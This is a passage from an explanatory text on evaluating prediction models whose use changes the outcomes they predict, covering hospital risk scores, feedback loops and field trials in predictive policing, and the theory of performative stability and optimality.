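To find out whether using a score helps, a hospital has to define what counts as using it. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates three steps: whether the score enters the doctor's decision, what the doctor decides, and what treatment the patient receives. A doctor may overrule the score, and a patient may never get the treatment the doctor ordered.

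They define five strategies, which can lead to quite different results at Hospital C. Suppose the score recommends treatment for all 200 patients. Doctors free to overrule it would treat 70 mild and 90 severe patients, and shortages or refusals would stop a random 10% of ordered treatments.

| Strategy | Expected events among the 200 |
|---|---|
| Care without the score | 51 |
| Doctors follow every recommendation and patients receive all treatment | 40 |
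| Doctors may overrule the score and patients receive all treatment | 46 |
| Doctors follow every recommendation but 10% of treatment is not delivered | 44 |
| Doctors may overrule the score and 10% of treatment is not delivered | 49 |

The same score could prevent 11 events or only about 2. Records from before launch are enough to estimate the first two rows, because the second requires only everyone's treated risk. Those records can't show how doctors will respond to a score the doctors have never seen, so the third and fifth rows need evidence from elsewhere.

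Knowing how often doctors follow the score overall isn't enough either. Yang and colleagues imagine two equally large groups, with treatment recommended for everyone. Treatment lowers the risk by 20 percentage points in one group and does nothing in the other. Doctors follow 70% of all recommendations whether they follow 90% in the first group and 50% in the second or the reverse, but the overall event rate is 4 percentage points lower in the first case.

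After a prediction tool launches, hospital records usually include the treatment and the outcome, but often leave out what happened before the treatment. A score may be stored without a doctor ever seeing it, and even if a log shows that it appeared on a screen, the doctor may not have considered it. If a flagged patient got the treatment, the doctor may have planned it anyway. If the patient didn't get it, the doctor may have ignored the score, considered and overruled it, or ordered the treatment only for the patient to refuse.

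Yang and colleagues' framework has no way to estimate the missing steps, and it leaves out effects that don't pass through treatment, such as closer monitoring. The researchers recommend that hospitals record whether the doctor used the score, what the doctor intended, what the patient received and why any of these differed. Recording the reasons would also make weighting more reliable. A patient who went untreated because the doctor thought they looked well probably had a lower risk than one who went untreated because the pharmacy had run out of the drug.

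## How can crime forecasts be checked when patrols change the record?

A police patrol can change both the number of crimes and the share of them that police record, whereas a medical treatment may prevent a death but doesn't change how the hospital counts deaths. The patrol may deter a burglar, which makes a forecast of burglary look too high, or record more offences, which makes the forecast look right.

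Suppose a neighbourhood normally has 100 offences a month. Residents report 30 of them and officers discover another 10, so software trained on past records forecasts 40 recorded offences. The police then send extra patrols.

| Effect of the extra patrols | Offences | Reported by residents | Discovered by officers | Total in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| They deter a fifth of offences | 80 | 24 | 8 | 32 |
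| They double the share that officers discover | 100 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| They do both | 80 | 24 | 16 | 40 |

In the last row, the patrols have prevented 20 offences, yet the total is the same as if they had done nothing. An evaluator who has only the totals can't separate the effect of deterrence from that of discovery, or either from an ordinary change in crime.

### Runaway feedback

The crimes that police discover on patrol cause a further problem when the software is retrained on the new records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, using a simple model of one officer and two areas, A and B. In the model, an urn holds one ball for each past incident, red for A and black for B.

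1. Each day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. The officer goes to the area of that colour, so patrols follow past records.
2. The officer discovers an offence with a probability equal to the area's crime rate.
3. If the officer discovers one, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

The area without the officer adds nothing to the urn, however much crime it has.

Suppose that a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering an offence in A and an 11% chance in B. The police send out 100 patrols a day, and each area starts with 10 records. Ignoring chance, the numbers develop like this:

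| Day | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | New records, A | New records, B | All records, A | All records, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 15.0 | 15.5 |
| 2 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 19.9 | 21.1 |
| 3 | 48.6 | 51.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 |
| 6 | 47.3 | 52.7 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 39.1 | 44.0 |

B has 11/21 of the crime, or 52.4%, and by the sixth day it already gets more than that share of the patrols. The drift doesn't stop there. If n is an area's number of past records and λ its crime rate, B's expected share of the new records is

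λ_B n_B / (λ_A n_A + λ_B n_B).

As long as B has the higher crime rate, its share of the new records is larger than its share of the old ones, so B's share of the total grows every day. Ensign and colleagues prove that B ends up with all the patrols.

The proof doesn't show how long this takes. At the rates in the table, B's share would reach 60% after about five months but 90% only after about 100 million years, because each day's discoveries have less effect as old records pile up. Real software discards old records, and if 1% of them dropped out each day, B's share would reach 90% in five to six years.

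Chance can matter more than a small difference in crime. If both areas have the same crime rate and start with one record each, every long-run split of the patrols is equally likely. If they start with ten records each, B's long-run share will usually be between 30% and 70%. The software would end up predicting a difference between the areas that doesn't exist, and the later records would match its prediction.

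### Offsetting the patrols

Ensign and colleagues correct for uneven patrols by discarding each discovered incident with a probability equal to its area's share of the patrols. Suppose A gets 90 patrols and B gets 10, and both have a crime rate of 10%. Officers discover nine offences in A and one in B. The police keep each record from A with probability 0.1 and the one from B with probability 0.9, so on average 0.9 records from each area enter the data. Dividing each count by the area's share of patrols would also make the areas equal (9/0.9 = 1/0.1 = 10). This is inverse-probability weighting again, with patrols in place of treatment.

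Residents' reports weaken the loop even without a correction, because they come in from both areas wherever the officer is. If reports and discoveries count equally, B's long-run share of patrols in the example is 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. The error grows if the crime rates differ more or the reports count for less. With rates of 10% and 20%, B should get 67% of the patrols. It gets 73% if reports again make up half the total weight, and 91% if they make up a tenth. When the data include both kinds of incident, the police should therefore discard only discoveries, which requires them to record how they learned of each offence.

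The team tested the correction on data from Oakland, California. The area with the most recorded drug incidents had 609, and a randomly chosen area had 7. Estimates of actual drug use were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, which meant the first area should get 61% of the patrols. When the urn was updated using only incidents discovered by patrols, the uncorrected version sent every patrol to the first area, while the corrected version settled near 61%. The team also corrected the data going into PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, in 300 simulated years. Without the correction, PredPol's forecasts swung widely from run to run. With it, they were still noisy but varied around the right value.

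The correction has limits that matter outside a simulation. It can't recover the crime rate of an area that officers never visit. It assumes that twice as many patrols discover twice as many offences, and that officers look equally hard everywhere, though they may look harder where a map predicts crime. It accounts for discovery but not deterrence. If patrols halve the offences in A, the corrected data will contain the halved rate, and the software may then send the patrols elsewhere.

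The police also need to know where their officers actually went. Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2026) mapped the movements of nearly 10,000 officers in 21 large American cities from anonymised smartphone data. Differences in police presence statistically explained 57% of the higher arrest rate in neighbourhoods with more Black residents. This is a strong reason not to treat arrest counts as a measure of offending, though it doesn't prove that presence caused the arrests, since police may also go where there is more crime. Such phone data could also supply the patrol shares the correction needs.

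### The Oakland simulation

The estimates of drug use in Oakland come from an earlier study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, *To predict and serve?* (2016). They chose drug crime because a national health survey asks people about drug use, which provides data that doesn't depend on the police. They combined the survey with a synthetic population (a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics) to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland.

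Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, apart from differences in population density, but police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard as in other areas. Most residents of those neighbourhoods were non-white and had low incomes. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011. The patrols it recommended would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups.

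Researchers tested for feedback by assuming that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and adding those incidents to the algorithm's data. The gap between its forecasts for targeted and untargeted places kept growing.

In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answers the objection that people don't always use drugs where they live. Lum replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing, and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social events. That makes a 200-fold gap hard to explain by location alone, but a party or nightclub may still be far from home, so the estimates are a rough guide to drug use on any one street. Another objection is that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Lum replies that the argument concerns any model trained on uncorrected police records.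 This is a fair warning, but drug offences are an extreme case because they seldom have a victim who calls the police, so the result can't be carried over to burglary. The study also doesn't show how strong the feedback is in a real city, because the 20% figure was an assumption.

More recent simulations have the same difficulty establishing a true crime rate. *FairSense* (2025) generates all its crimes artificially, so the true rate is known but does not describe a real place. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) uses real records from Baltimore, but treats them as a complete list of crimes, applies one reporting rate to every neighbourhood and leaves out deterrence.

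### Los Angeles and Kent

Field trials can measure the effect of patrols instead of assuming it. The best-known ones took place between 2011 and 2013, and Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, report the results. Two of the researchers were co-founders of PredPol and three others were on its advisory board. Their algorithm treats crimes like earthquakes, which raise the chance of aftershocks nearby. The expected rate of crime in box n at time t is

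λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μₙ is the box's long-term rate and the sum runs over its past crimes. Each crime, at time tᵢ, leads to θ further crimes on average, and ω sets how quickly that extra risk fades.

In three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department, the algorithm and a crime analyst each marked boxes of 150 by 150 metres, usually 20 per 12-hour shift. A random draw decided whose map the officers received that day, and the officers did not know there were two kinds of map. The trial covered 510 days and measured accuracy against recorded burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles. Victims report most such crimes, so what patrols discover should affect the record much less than it does for drug crimes.

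On days when officers had the analyst's map, the algorithm's map stayed hidden, which gave the researchers a holdout group of days. They report this comparison for the Southwest division, along with a silent trial in two districts of Kent, in England. The figures are the shares of crimes that fell inside the marked boxes:

| Place | Officers had the map? | Algorithm | Analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | No | 9.8% | 6.8% |
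| Sevenoaks, Kent | No | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | No | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | Yes | 3.9% | 2.2% |

The algorithm located recorded crime better than the analysts did, though more than 90% of crimes fell outside its boxes. Its hit rate in Southwest dropped when officers used the map, as one would expect if patrols deterred crime, but the drop rests on 46 hits against 38 and could easily be chance. Patrols may also have affected the results on hidden days, because about 97% of the algorithm's boxes stayed the same from one day to the next, so officers had often patrolled a hidden box the day before. Mohler and colleagues cite evidence that a patrol's effect lasts only about two hours, in which case the previous day's patrols wouldn't matter much.

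The trial's evidence that patrols reduced crime is weaker. Mohler and colleagues report a 7.4% reduction, or 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, at average patrol levels. They get this figure from a regression of daily crime on the minutes officers spent in the algorithm's boxes, and nobody assigned those minutes at random. Officers went to the boxes when they had time to spare, so a day with many crimes may have left them less time for patrols. Days with more patrols would then have less crime even if the patrols had prevented none.

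The random draw allows a more direct comparison of crime under the two maps. Southwest had 981 crimes on the 117 days when officers had the algorithm's map and 986 on the 117 days when they had the analyst's. The Foothill division had 346 and 347, on 62 days each. With counts this size, chance could hide a true difference of about 8% in either direction. The trial is good evidence that the algorithm predicted recorded property crime better than the analysts did, but it doesn't establish that using the algorithm reduced crime.

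A 2012 randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, also compared forecasts with ordinary hotspot maps. RAND, a research organisation, evaluated it and found no reduction in property crime, though the trial was small and some districts didn't carry out the programme fully.

### Philadelphia

In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) studied what officers should do with a forecast map, whereas most of the researchers in Los Angeles wanted to know whose map was better. The team, led from Temple University, worked with the city's police and had no financial interest in the forecasting software, HunchLab. They randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. One group patrolled as usual, without the forecasts. In the other three, officers heard about the forecast areas at roll-call. Two of these groups also had a car dedicated to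 those areas, marked in one group and unmarked in the other.

The forecasts covered property crime for three months in 2015, then violent crime for another three months after a new random draw. For each eight-hour shift, HunchLab chose three squares per district, each 500 feet across. The researchers counted recorded crime in those squares and the ones around them, because officers had to drive through the neighbouring streets.

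Districts with marked cars had 31% fewer property crimes in the forecast areas than expected, but the 95% interval runs from a 73% reduction to a 78% increase. The interval is wide because there was little crime to prevent. The control districts had 68 property crimes in the forecast areas over the whole phase, or about one per district per week. The other patrol methods did not clearly reduce crime either. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates such studies, concludes that the experiment did not have its intended effects.

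Ratcliffe and colleagues tested the forecasts' accuracy only in the control districts, since patrols could have changed crime in the others. The forecast areas covered 7% of the land in the control districts and contained 14% of the property crimes, about twice as many as random areas of that size would. This probably understates how accurate HunchLab could be. The experiment required it to pick three squares in every district, even quiet ones, and the software sometimes randomly replaced a top choice because officers elsewhere had complained of boredom.

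### Chicago's list of people

Forecasts about people can distort the record just as forecasts about places can. In March 2013 the Chicago police put 426 people on a Strategic Subjects List because a model rated them at high risk of being murdered. For each person, the model counted how many people arrested with them, or with one of their co-arrestees, had later become homicide victims. Commanders received the list with almost no instructions, and most simply told officers to make contact with the people on it.

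*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) is an evaluation of the programme for RAND. The police would not choose people for the list at random, so the researchers compared those on it with similar people who were not, weighted to match on arrests, age and other records. After a year, people on the list were no less likely to have been shot or killed. They were 2.88 times as likely to have been arrested for a shooting, but this figure rests on only nine arrests. The Chicago police attributed the difference to officers looking through the list for suspects after a shooting.

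If so, checking the list against arrests would overstate its accuracy, because being on it made an arrest more likely. The list's developers later said that 29% of the top 400 people on a newer version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. How well that figure measures the model's accuracy depends on how many of those people were victims and how many were suspects.

Death counts are harder to distort in this way. Of the 405 people murdered in Chicago in the year after the list came out, three were on it. Those three made up 0.7% of the list, while 0.4% of the 17,754 other people with at least one such link to a homicide victim were murdered. Saunders and colleagues did not set out to test the model's accuracy, and three deaths are too few to test it. The true risk for people on the list could have been from about 0.15% to 2%, so it isn't clear that the model predicted murders any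 better than having a link did.

### Yardsticks that depend less on patrols

All these evaluations are now history, and the software has changed since. Outsiders have found it hard to replace them. The Markup (2021) noted that the companies behind such programs had not released their raw data, and *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) still describes research on the accuracy of hotspot forecasts as scarce. An evaluator who does get access has several alternatives to the full police record:

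| Yardstick | Main advantage | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | Leaves out what patrols discover | Some neighbourhoods call the police less readily, and drug offences rarely prompt a call |
| Victim surveys | Include crimes that nobody reported | Too few people per neighbourhood, and some forget or conceal what happened |
| Homicides | Police record nearly all of them | Too rare for small areas, and may follow a different pattern from other crimes |
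| Randomly assigned patrols | Patrols no longer follow the forecast | The record still mixes deterrence with discovery, and crime may move elsewhere |

Emergency calls are the easiest to obtain, and they work best for burglary and car theft. But if two areas have the same burglary rate, and residents report half of the burglaries in one and a quarter in the other, the first will seem to have twice the rate of the second. A forecast trained on calls would repeat this error, and a test based on calls would not reveal it.

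Large enough household surveys could reveal crimes that police records miss. But to measure a burglary rate of 3% to within one percentage point, an evaluator would need answers from about 1,100 households, far more than a box of 150 by 150 metres usually contains. Surveys can therefore show how reporting differs between large districts or groups of people, but they can't test forecasts for individual city blocks. Homicides are too rare to test forecasts at this scale either. It would take about 26,000 such boxes to cover Chicago, so in a year with 405 murders, nearly all of the boxes would have none.

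Random assignment is the only one of the four that can show what the patrols did, but it must be paired with an outcome that officers don't produce themselves. Suppose the police send extra patrols to a random half of the hotspots the software marks, and the patrols both deter and discover offences, as in the last row of the table at the start of this section. The full record would show 40 offences a month both with and without the extra patrols, as if the patrols had no effect. Residents' reports would be 24 with the extra patrols and 30 without, correctly reflecting the one-fifth drop in offences. The places without extra patrols would also show whether the forecast was right about crime under ordinary policing.

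This still assumes that patrols don't change how often people call the police. A resident who sees an officer may report a theft in person, and one who resents the patrols may stop reporting crimes. Both would reduce calls even if crime stayed the same. A survey could check for this, and it would need only enough people to compare all the patrolled areas together with all the unpatrolled areas together.

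## What do stability results guarantee about accuracy?

A stability result guarantees that a model fits the data from its own deployment as well as any model of the same type could. The predictions may still differ from the risk people would face without treatment, and a different model might have been more accurate on the data its deployment would have produced.

In the patrol example, retraining on discovered crimes eventually sent every officer to one area. In 2020, Juan Carlos Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner worked out when repeated retraining instead converges to a stable model, and how good that model is.

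### Every model has its own data

In the 2020 framework, the data depend on the model. If θ stands for a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the distribution map D(θ) gives the mix of cases and outcomes that appears once someone deploys that model. In this notation, a model's performative risk is

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ).

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all. A performatively stable model only has to be the best model for the data it produced, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. Repeated retraining means choosing, in each round, the model with the lowest average loss on the previous model's data:

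θ(next) = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ(current)).

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that stability is much easier to check than optimality. A hospital with plenty of records can retrain its model on them and see whether the model changes. To check optimality, it would have to know how every other model would have performed on the data its own use would have produced.

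### A coin that responds to its forecast

The 2020 paper illustrates the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is 1 for half of the cases and −1 for the others. The model predicts a probability of ½ + θX, and the event's actual probability is

½ + μX + εθX.

Here μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the feedback. If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, a developer who ignores feedback chooses θ = μ = 0.2. After deployment, the event occurs in 72% of cases with X = 1, although the model predicted 70%. With repeated retraining, θ moves to 0.22, then 0.222, and settles at μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.222. The model with the lowest performative risk has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25.

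| Model | θ | Prediction for X = 1 | Actual rate for X = 1 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback | 0.200 | 70.0% | 72.0% | 0.2020 |
| Stable | 0.222 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
| Optimal | 0.250 | 75.0% | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

The stable model is perfectly calibrated and the optimal one is not, yet the optimal model has the smaller error. If the prediction is p and the actual rate is q, the average squared error is

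(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part measures miscalibration, and the second measures how uncertain the event is. The optimal model's prediction is more extreme than the actual event rate, which adds 0.0006 to the first part. But the more extreme prediction also pushes the event rate further from 50%, which reduces the second part by 0.0012.

If the event is a loan default, this gain in accuracy comes partly from high-risk borrowers defaulting slightly more often. Low performative risk means outcomes are easy to predict, which may not be what borrowers or the bank want.

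The stable model is sometimes optimal too. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) describes an app that predicts travel time on a fixed route. If it predicts a slow trip, fewer people take the route and the trip gets faster. Suppose the trip takes 30 minutes in dry weather, rain adds 12, and each minute the forecast goes above 30 removes 0.2 minutes of traffic delay. The stable forecast for a rainy day is 40 minutes, and the trip then takes 42 − 0.2 × 10 = 40 minutes. This forecast is optimal because it has no error. With yes-or-no events such as deaths and defaults, a prediction that changes the average outcome also changes the uncertainty, so matching the average may not give the lowest error.

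### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model, whatever the starting point, under three conditions:

- **The loss is smooth.** A small change in the data or the model changes the slope of the loss curve only a little. The constant β is the most the slope can change per unit of change in either.
- **The loss is strongly convex.** The loss curve is shaped like a bowl with no flat stretch at the bottom. The constant γ is the least it curves anywhere.
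- **The data are not too sensitive to the model.** Changing the parameters by one unit moves the data by at most ε, and ε is less than γ/β. The researchers measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that cases would have to move to turn one set of data into the other.

In the proof, a one-unit change in the model moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss curve by at most εβ. Because the curve bends by at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, each round of retraining brings the model closer to the stable one. With a ratio of 0.5, the distance between them falls to less than a thousandth of its original size after ten rounds.

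Without any one of these conditions, retraining can fail to settle:

- If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, even very weak feedback can be enough. In the paper's example, the loss is βyθ, θ lies between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ. A positive θ makes y positive, so the best reply is θ = −1. That makes y negative, so the best reply is θ = 1, and the model flips forever.
- If the loss is strongly convex but not smooth, a small change in the data can change the best model a great deal.
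- If ε is γ/β or more, the data can move so far in each round that retraining overshoots.

Decisions based on a cut-off break the third condition however small the treatment's effect, because a tiny change in the score can change who gets treated. Suppose Hospital A treats its 200 flagged patients only if their score is at least 30%. They score 40%, so doctors treat them, and 20% have the event. The retrained model then gives such patients a score of 20%, so doctors stop treating them, and 40% have the event. With each retraining, the score switches between 40% and 20%, so no single score is stable.

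Developers can choose a smooth loss, and they can make a simple model's loss strongly convex by adding a penalty for large parameters. The loss of a deep neural network generally isn't strongly convex. A larger penalty raises γ, which allows stronger feedback, but it also moves the model away from the best fit. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that rescaling the parameters doesn't help, because it leaves the critical ratio εβ/γ unchanged. They also show that γ/β is the exact limit on ε for developers who adjust a model in small steps, as it is for those who fully retrain it.

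The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues simulated a lender with data on 18,357 people. Applicants could change three of their ten recorded characteristics, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and failed to settle when they responded strongly. With the penalty used in the simulation, γ was about 0.05 and β was at least 2, so the guarantee required ε below about 0.03. Of the values of ε they tested, only 0.01 was low enough. Adjusting the model in small steps also worked for weak responses, although none of the tested values met the paper's condition for that method.

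### A stable score that matches neither risk

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Suppose a hospital has many such patients and, as in the earlier example of a published risk, its doctors treat a share of them equal to the score p. The event rate is then

R(p) = 0.50 − 0.40p.

The first model, trained before anyone acted on scores, correctly predicts the untreated risk of 50%. Doctors then treat half the patients, and 30% of all patients have the event. A model retrained on those records predicts 30%, so doctors treat fewer patients and 38% have the event. With further retraining, the predictions go to 38%, 34.8% and 36.1%, and eventually settle at 0.50/1.40, or 35.7%.

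All three conditions hold in this example. For squared error and a single score, γ equals β, so ε only has to be below 1, and here it is 0.4. The final score, 35.7%, is also perfectly calibrated to the outcomes under deployment. But it is an average of the treated and untreated risks, and it depends on how readily this hospital's doctors prescribe the treatment.

| Published score | Patients treated | Event rate | Average squared error |
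|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the untreated risk) | 50% | 30% | 0.250 |
| 35.7% (stable) | 35.7% | 35.7% | 0.230 |
| 38.9% (lowest performative risk) | 38.9% | 34.4% | 0.228 |
| 100% | 100% | 10% | 0.900 |

Retraining improved measured accuracy but led to almost six more events per 100 patients than the original score. The score with the lowest performative risk is only slightly better for patients. A score of 100% would prevent the most events, but it has by far the largest error because it is wrong for nine patients in ten.

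### Updating after interventions

In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) explain why the second score is wrong even if its developers make no statistical mistake. The developers train the new score on patients whom doctors treated because of the old score, then withdraw the old score, so the new one is too low. It would be correct only if doctors kept seeing the old score.

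The same error can make a dangerous drug look safe. Suppose doctors take many patients off a drug because a score shows that it raises their risk of emergency admission. The records list these patients as taking the drug when the software scored them, but many avoided admission because they stopped taking it. A model trained on these records will underestimate the drug's danger, and doctors who rely on the model may leave later patients on the drug.

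Liley and colleagues assume that a higher score always leads to more intervention, and that the response has no jumps. Each patient then has exactly one stable score, and successive scores fall alternately above and below it. The scores approach the stable score if each extra point of score lowers the event rate by less than one point throughout the range they pass through. If each extra point lowers the rate by more than one point around the stable score, the scores end up alternating between two values. In the example above, treatment cuts the risk by 40 points. If doctors treated three more patients in every hundred for each extra point of score, each point would lower the event rate by 1.2 points, and the scores would never settle with retraining.

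The team also constructed a case in which developers adopt a method that fits the data better, but the new model is less accurate in use than the old one. The interventions change along with the model, so gains on data unaffected by interventions don't carry over to deployment. Managers who compared the two models' performance after deployment might reject a real improvement.

One alternative is to keep using the old scores when a new one is introduced. Doctors act on the first score, then on a second score that estimates the remaining risk, and so on. They then use each score in the situation in which it was trained. In a simplified model, Liley and colleagues show that this can move everyone's risk towards the same level, where doctors would leave treatment unchanged. But the total cost of treatment has no limit, and under other assumptions the scores vary chaotically. The team also suggests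 modelling the interventions explicitly, specifying them directly, or keeping a holdout group from which to train each new model.

Ordinary retraining is harmless if nobody acts on the predictions, as when a surgeon uses a score only to tell patients what to expect. Liley and colleagues also see a practical benefit in stability, because doctors are more likely to trust a score that doesn't keep changing.

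### Stable models with the highest performative risk

The 2020 paper shows that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. In the coin example, the two models' values of θ differed by only 0.028.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that this limit can be too loose to mean anything. In their example, the data equal εθ and the loss is −βθ × data + γθ²/2. As an illustration, imagine a music service whose recommendations lean towards rock (θ = −1) or jazz (θ = 1), and whose listeners' tastes move to 0.75θ in response. The loss is lower when the recommendations match the listeners' tastes, with a penalty for leaning far in either direction. If β and γ are both 1, the performative risk is

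PR(θ) = −0.25θ².

The service starts at θ = 1 with a performative risk of −0.25. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ falls to 0.75, 0.56 and 0.42 and converges to 0. The performative risk rises to −0.14, −0.08 and −0.04 and converges to 0, its highest possible value. Each round fits the model better to the latest observed tastes, but weaker recommendations produce weaker tastes, which are harder to match.

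In this example, ε is 0.75 and γ/β is 1, so convergence is guaranteed, but to the worst model. The same happens for any ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β. The bound on the distance is 1.5, which is useless because no permitted model is more than 1 from the stable one.

Miller and colleagues therefore prefer to minimise performative risk directly. If ε is below γ/(2β) and the data respond regularly enough to the model, performative risk is bowl-shaped, so developers can search for its lowest point. A faster method is to estimate how the data respond to different models and calculate which model would do best. Both methods require deploying several models to learn how people react, including some that turn out to be poor. The result is also only as good as the loss function. The music service, for example, would minimise its loss by giving everyone a strong taste for one genre.

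### Predictions that pass every test

As mentioned earlier, Perdomo proved in 2025 that some predictions always match the outcomes they cause. It follows that developers can reach stability without any limit on the sensitivity of outcomes to predictions, provided that the predictions change only the outcomes and not the recorded features. The evaluator first chooses a set of tests. Each test is a function c(x, p) of a person's features x and prediction p, and the predictions pass if

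average of c(x, p) × (y − p) ≈ 0.

A test that equals 1 for everybody checks whether the average prediction matches the average outcome. One that equals 1 for women and 0 for men checks the same thing for women. Predictions that pass all the tests satisfy outcome indistinguishability. If a computer simulated each person's outcome by tossing a coin weighted by the prediction, an evaluator with only these tests could not tell the simulated outcomes from the real ones.

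To find such predictions, the forecasting software handles cases one at a time. For each case, it uses its past errors on similar cases to choose a prediction at which the errors above and below cancel out. After n cases, the final model picks at random one of the n rules used along the way. Its average error on each test shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, Perdomo proves that a model that passes suitable tests is also stable, meaning that no model in a chosen comparison group would have a lower loss on the data the stable model produced.

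The random choice makes this possible even with a cut-off. At Hospital A, where doctors treat patients with a score of at least 30%, the software could give a random half of the 200 flagged patients a score of 30% and the other half 29.99%. Of the 100 patients who are treated, 20 have the event, and of the 100 who aren't, 40 do. Overall, 30% have the event, as predicted, and a test that varies smoothly with the score can't separate 29.99% from 30%. But half of these patients have missed treatment at random, and 60 of the 200 have the event instead of the 40 who would have under the original score.

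Perdomo gives an example with no features. The event's probability is one percentage point above the prediction if the prediction is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who chooses randomly between 50% and a number just above it passes every smooth test, but has an average squared error of about 0.25, no better than always predicting 50% for a fair coin. If the forecaster always predicted 0%, the event would occur 1% of the time and the average squared error would be 0.01.

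### Learning from people who react

The results so far mostly assume unlimited data. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how accurate a model trained on a sample will be for the whole population when either group may react to its predictions. In the worst case, the sample reacts in ways that confirm the predictions, while the population reacts in ways that make them wrong. For example, drivers in a city where an app is on trial might follow its forecasts while drivers elsewhere do the opposite.

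The team proved upper limits on the resulting error. Each limit has one part due to chance, which shrinks as the sample grows, and another that depends on the share of people who react. A larger sample doesn't remove the second part if that share stays the same. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. An upper limit can rise without the actual error rising, so the proofs show that the guarantee gets weaker, not that every influential model becomes less accurate.

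German employment records illustrate the limits of these guarantees. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had at least one change in their records 14 days later. If a job centre retrained a model on the changed records, the model's average log loss for the population would exceed its loss on those records by at most about 0.3, with 95% confidence. Chance accounts for 0.01 of this margin and people's reactions for 0.29. Since always predicting 50% gives a log loss of 0.69, a margin of 0.3 is too wide for the job centre to learn much about the model's accuracy.

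The records also don't show that predictions caused any of the changes. Rodemann and colleagues call the exercise an illustration, because a real application would need stored predictions, which are rarely available. They also simulated a job centre that sends between 1% and 50% of job seekers to training, and assumed that training always leads to a job. The limit became weaker as the centre sent more people to training.

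Their advice is to use the original model for new people, because retraining on changed records weakens the guarantee, and to use the later records to estimate how many people react. This assumes nothing else has changed. If the original model is ten years old, ordinary drift may be a bigger problem than feedback.

### Can anyone measure the sensitivity?

For most real deployments, nobody can show that ε is small enough for the convergence guarantee. ε is the largest change in the data per unit of change in the model, over every pair of models the organisation might deploy. Comparing two deployed models gives this ratio for only one pair. A high ratio can show that the condition fails, but a low one can't show that it holds, because another pair might have a higher ratio.

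The hospital with risks of 50% and 10% is a simpler case. Suppose doctors see a score of 30% for a random half of the patients and 40% for the other half. The event rates would be 38% and 34%, a fall of 0.4 points per point of score. This resembles the test with random predictions described earlier, and it would give a fair estimate for scores in that range. But it would miss the jump in the response at 60%, above which doctors treat everyone.

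Other changes also make it hard to measure a model's effect on the data. If defaults rise the year after a bank replaces its scorecard, the economy may be responsible. To find out, the bank would have to run both scorecards at once on randomly chosen applicants. That can still miss effects that depend on everyone facing the same scorecard, such as applicants sharing advice about how to raise their scores. Measuring how far the data have moved is also hard if each case has many variables. The 2020 paper's guarantee for finite samples relies on such distances, and with ten variables, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many cases.

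The framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever the organisation deployed before. Borrowers may take years to learn how a new scorecard works, so data from its first year can differ from data from its fifth. Researchers have extended the theory to gradual responses, but an evaluator then has to estimate both how much people adapt and how quickly.

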